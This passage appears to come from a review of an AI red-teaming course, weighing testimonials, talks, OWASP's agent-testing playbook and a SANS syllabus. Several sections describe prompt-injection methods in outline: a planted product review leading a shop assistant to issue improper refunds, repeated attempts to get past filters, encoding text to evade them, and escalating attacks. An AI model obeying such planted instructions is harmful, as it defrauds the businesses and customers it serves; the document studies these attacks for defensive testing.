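Suppose each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 51% for 35 attempts and 87% for 100. A program could send that many in minutes. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some systems resist a whole family of attacks. Still, a filter that stops 98% of attempts may not be enough to protect a tool that issues refunds.

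The course page for *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, includes the abstract of a talk based on experience at Salesforce. Like Haddix, the speaker considers three layers mandatory, in this case access management, a protected perimeter and guardrails. The speaker also wants the API itself to block data theft by agents that have logged in properly, which makes the overall combination much the same as Haddix's.

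The abstract also gives a 68.8% "violation rate" for prompt injection. It doesn't identify the systems, the defences or the number of attempts, so this figure can't be compared with Haddix's estimate. If it were the success rate against systems with all three layers, his estimate would look far too generous. A useful test would measure how often attackers succeed when they can adapt to the defences, and how many ordinary requests the filters block.

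Because the failure rate is so uncertain, the shop's safest option is to set limits that hold when the model fails. If the refund tool accepts only the logged-in customer's own orders, a planted review can't cause the assistant to send money to a stranger. It might still cause the assistant to refund a sofa that the customer intends to keep. To prevent that, the shop needs software that enforces a rule about returns, or an employee who checks that the sofa has come back.

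## What students and reviewers have said

No student seems to have published a review of *Attacking AI*. Arcanum prints no testimonials on its sales pages for the April run or the September 2026 run. Students may have discussed the class in its private Discord channels, but outsiders can't read those. There are no public complaints either, but that is no more informative than the lack of praise.

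Students of other AI security courses do write about them. ch3ngo's *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* goes through a training path from the company Hack The Box module by module and gives star ratings. harrisonm covers three courses in *Making frogs purr* and admits taking them partly to get past recruiters who filter résumés by certificate. Arcanum's sales pages for *Attacking AI* don't mention a certificate, so its students may have less reason to announce that they took it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Arcanum doesn't advertise a certificate for its other AI course either, and students did post about that one.

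### Praise for Arcanum's other courses

Red Blue Purple AI, the sister course on using AI for security work, has six testimonials from named students on its sales page, *Red, Blue, Purple AI 2.0*, all enthusiastic. Kristoffer Sketch writes that nothing else in seven years of studying security had left him so eager to try things out. Daniel Pajtak lists what the second day covered, including policy writing, detection rules and a bot that does some of a security chief's work. Michael Medenblik praises the technical depth and the well-known security people who joined in. Bharanisai M found the custom ChatGPT prompts practical.

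Arcanum chose these comments, so unsurprisingly none contains a complaint. They are some evidence of how well Haddix teaches, since he teaches both courses himself, live, over two days and at the same price. But they are not evidence about the material in *Attacking AI*, because someone can be very good at showing students how to build a policy bot and still teach them little about testing a furniture shop's refund tool.

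Arcanum also publishes three testimonials for Haddix's web hacking course on *The Bug Hunter's Methodology (TBHM)*. One student likes that he adds context and real examples to the techniques. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla recommends the class even to experts and mentions the students' constant side conversation. Jonathan Dunn (XSSDoctor) calls it the best money he ever spent. Dunn seems to be friendly with the company, because Haddix joked in Executive Offense's *Arcanum At Camp* that XSSDoctor might bring out a laptop at Arcanum's meetup "again".

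Cyber Sekler's blog post, *The Bug Hunter's Methodology Live Course Review*, is a more useful student account. Cyber Sekler already knew some of the content but still learned new techniques and tools. The highlights were Haddix's stories and the other students, some of whom had written tools he was teaching. Cyber Sekler also considers the course suitable for beginners, though Arcanum warns on its sales page that it isn't aimed at them. The closest any of these accounts comes to criticizing Haddix's teaching is that some content was familiar. *Attacking AI* might have the same problem, since experienced web testers will already know much of what it covers outside the model.

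The most detailed review is of a different Arcanum course, with a different teacher. Hacklido's *TBHM expansion from zero to BAC hero course review* covers a class costing about $200 on broken access control, which can let one customer open another's order. The reviewer praises the teacher's patience and his long, unhurried videos. The reviewer says the course led to no bug bounties but helped to find one access control flaw at work, and still considers PortSwigger's free Web Security Academy the best place to learn, though too hard for some beginners.

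That reviewer disclosed winning the seat in a giveaway on X. Arcanum also gives away class places, according to Executive Offense, so readers may want to check whether future reviewers of *Attacking AI* paid for it.

### Invitations and reactions to the free talk

Haddix has given the free talk at several events since 2025. It was a keynote at DEF CON's Bug Bounty Village, according to Conference Intel, and at BSides Seattle in 2026. He also gave it that year at NDC Security, a conference for software developers and security staff, according to a video listing titled *Attacking AI*, and in the AI Zone at Black Hat in August.

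Organisers expect the talk to interest their audiences, but they were booking an hour from a well-known speaker, and most had no reason to ask how well he teaches a two-day course. OWASP is the exception, because it sold the full course as conference training under the title *Attacking AI*. That is a better sign of the course's quality than a keynote, and a second booking by the same conference would be better still, since the organisers would have heard from the students by then.

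Reports of audience reactions come from Arcanum. Haddix wrote in Executive Offense that he gave a related beginners' talk, "Prompt Injection 101", to a packed room in 2025. Bonner (2026), Arcanum's lead security engineer, confirms in *Team Arcanum* that the Black Hat talk took place and says that two panels at the event went well, but doesn't describe the response to the talk.

Haddix has also appeared in at least two of NetworkChuck's videos, which have probably brought the subject to far more people than any conference did. The videos are interviews with him, so they don't count as reviews of the course.

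Conference Intel has published two reviews of the talk, but it labels both "AI review", so neither counts as a reviewer's opinion. They also disagree. The one for BSides Seattle, on a page titled *Attacking AI*, praises "original work from the field" and calls it the most practical talk of its kind "I've seen". The one for DEF CON calls it "solid craft, not groundbreaking research" and says that other people had already documented the individual findings. That last point seems fair, since Kroll and SpecterOps describe similar flaws from their own client work.

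Prospective students can watch a recording of the free hour-long talk, which Antisyphon Training's *Anti-Cast* (2025) said would cover Haddix's seven-point methodology. That is a sensible precaution before paying for a nonrefundable course, although a recording can't show how he runs the labs or answers students' questions.

### OWASP's use of the taxonomy

The best evidence that someone outside Arcanum finds its material useful is OWASP's *Secure Agent Playbook* (2026), an open-source collection of security procedures for AI agents. A coding agent such as Claude Code can follow one of these procedures to test a chatbot for prompt injection. The maintainers write in the project's README that this procedure "is built on" the Arcanum taxonomy, which its licence lets anyone reuse with credit. The software directory Ecosyste.ms copied the README in April 2026.

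The play lists 13 intents, 18 techniques and 20 evasions, which make 4,680 combinations of one each, so OWASP tells the tester where to start. The tester begins with the most damaging intents, then tries indirect routes such as documents and tool results, and uses disguises last, against defences that have already blocked a plain attack. At the furniture shop, the tester would try to get an improper refund through the chat box, then through a planted review, and would encode the text only if a filter had stopped it.

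The play may also draw on the course's method. It begins by mapping the inputs and ends with a checklist of five layers of defence: the ecosystem, the model, the prompt, the data and the application. Together, the mapping and the five layers match the first six of Arcanum's seven steps, in the same order. Only the seventh, the pivot to other systems, is missing. Coincidence seems unlikely, but the likeness could have another explanation, since OWASP credits the taxonomy and doesn't mention the seven steps.

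The maintainers evidently found the taxonomy clear enough to turn into a procedure. That is some evidence about the course, because Haddix presents the taxonomy there, but not about how well he teaches it. OWASP's volunteers run many projects, so one project's choice isn't an endorsement by the whole organisation. OWASP has also sold places on the course, so it isn't completely independent.

It is unclear how many people use the play. When Ecosyste.ms made its copy, the project was eleven days old and had six stars on GitHub. The play seems to be based on an early version of the taxonomy. Its three lists have 51 entries in total, fewer than half as many as the taxonomy had before version 1.6.1, according to Executive Offense. Crescendo, the attack that escalates over a conversation, isn't among the play's 18 techniques. Unless the maintainers have updated it since, a tester who relies on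 the play will miss many of the newer attacks on agents.

### How the syllabus compares with SANS SEC536

A buyer who can't find student reviews can compare syllabuses instead. The closest match is SEC536, a SANS course by Foster Nethercott and Mick Douglas on penetration testing of AI systems. The table shows what each company had published by late November 2026.

| | *Attacking AI* | SEC536 |
|---|---|---|
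| Length | Two days, 14 scheduled hours | Three days with an instructor, or 18 hours self-paced |
| Format | Live online, with recordings afterwards | In person, live online, or self-paced over four months |
| Labs | One named lab, on prompt injection, and a group exercise in threat modelling | 15 full labs |
| Certification | None mentioned | Prepares students for the GAIPT exam |
| Agents | Architecture and risks, with no named lab | Attacks on single agents and groups of agents, with a lab |
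| MCP | Not named | Attacks on MCP servers, with a lab |
| To keep | Recordings | Recordings, books and a virtual machine with all the labs |

On paper, SEC536 offers much more practice than Haddix's course. Even without lectures, there would be only 72 minutes for each of its 15 labs, so students may have to finish some at home, where they can rerun them on the virtual machine. That machine needs a fairly powerful computer with an Intel processor, and SANS warns that recent Apple laptops can't run it. Haddix may run more labs than the one he names, and Arcanum's free hub offers dozens, but the buyer has no written promise of them.

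The difference on agents and MCP matters because Haddix watches agents with tools more closely than any other area. SANS teaches attacks through tool descriptions and rug pulls. Arcanum's taxonomy covers both, and Haddix may well teach them in the current class. He also lists MCP in the syllabus of Red Blue Purple AI, where students learn to use it. Anyone considering *Attacking AI* mainly for MCP may want to ask him whether it covers these attacks before paying.

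SEC536 also covers attacks on image recognition, theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and recovering a system prompt from the timing of a model's replies. Some of this is of little use to a tester whose clients rent their models from other companies. The *Attacking AI* syllabus gives more space to privacy law and responsible disclosure, and Haddix's assessment procedure and consulting cases may suit a tester who wants to know how an assessment runs from start to finish.

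The SANS course is very new. In May 2026, SANS still labelled it "alpha" and listed two days, ten labs and no certification. The course has grown quickly since then, but one part of the current description still mentions two days of attacks, so buyers should treat its syllabus with some caution too. They should also compare the prices, which SANS lists with its course dates.

The GAIPT certification is even newer. GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, currently sells the exam only with a course and will open it to everyone on 9 February 2027. Candidates have to attack systems in a supervised lab, which tests skill better than multiple-choice questions do. For someone who needs to satisfy recruiters like the ones harrisonm describes, the exam may determine which course to choose.

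### Whether students find more flaws

Neither Arcanum nor SANS publishes figures on whether students find more flaws after the course. The closest evidence is the Hacklido reviewer's access control bug, but that is one person's report about another teacher's class, and the reviewer might have found the bug anyway.

The GAIPT exam won't settle this either. Passing it can show that someone can attack an AI system, but a skilled tester might have passed without taking SEC536. Solving practice puzzles is even weaker evidence. Bonner reports that a ten-year-old solved five out of five prompt injection challenges at Arcanum's DEF CON table. Bonner takes this as a sign of the talent coming into the field, but it also suggests that such puzzles are a poor measure of whether someone can test a company's whole application.

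A proper study would take testers of similar experience and send a random half of them on the course. Both halves would test the same application, perhaps a copy of the furniture shop with known faults built in. The researchers would count the real flaws each tester found, the false alarms and the hours spent, and would record flaws in the model separately from those in the ordinary software around it. The group that skipped the course might do nearly as well on the ordinary software, and an employer could then see what the course adds for an experienced web tester. Ideally, that group would also get two days with Arcanum's free labs and taxonomy, the cheapest alternative to the $2,000 course.
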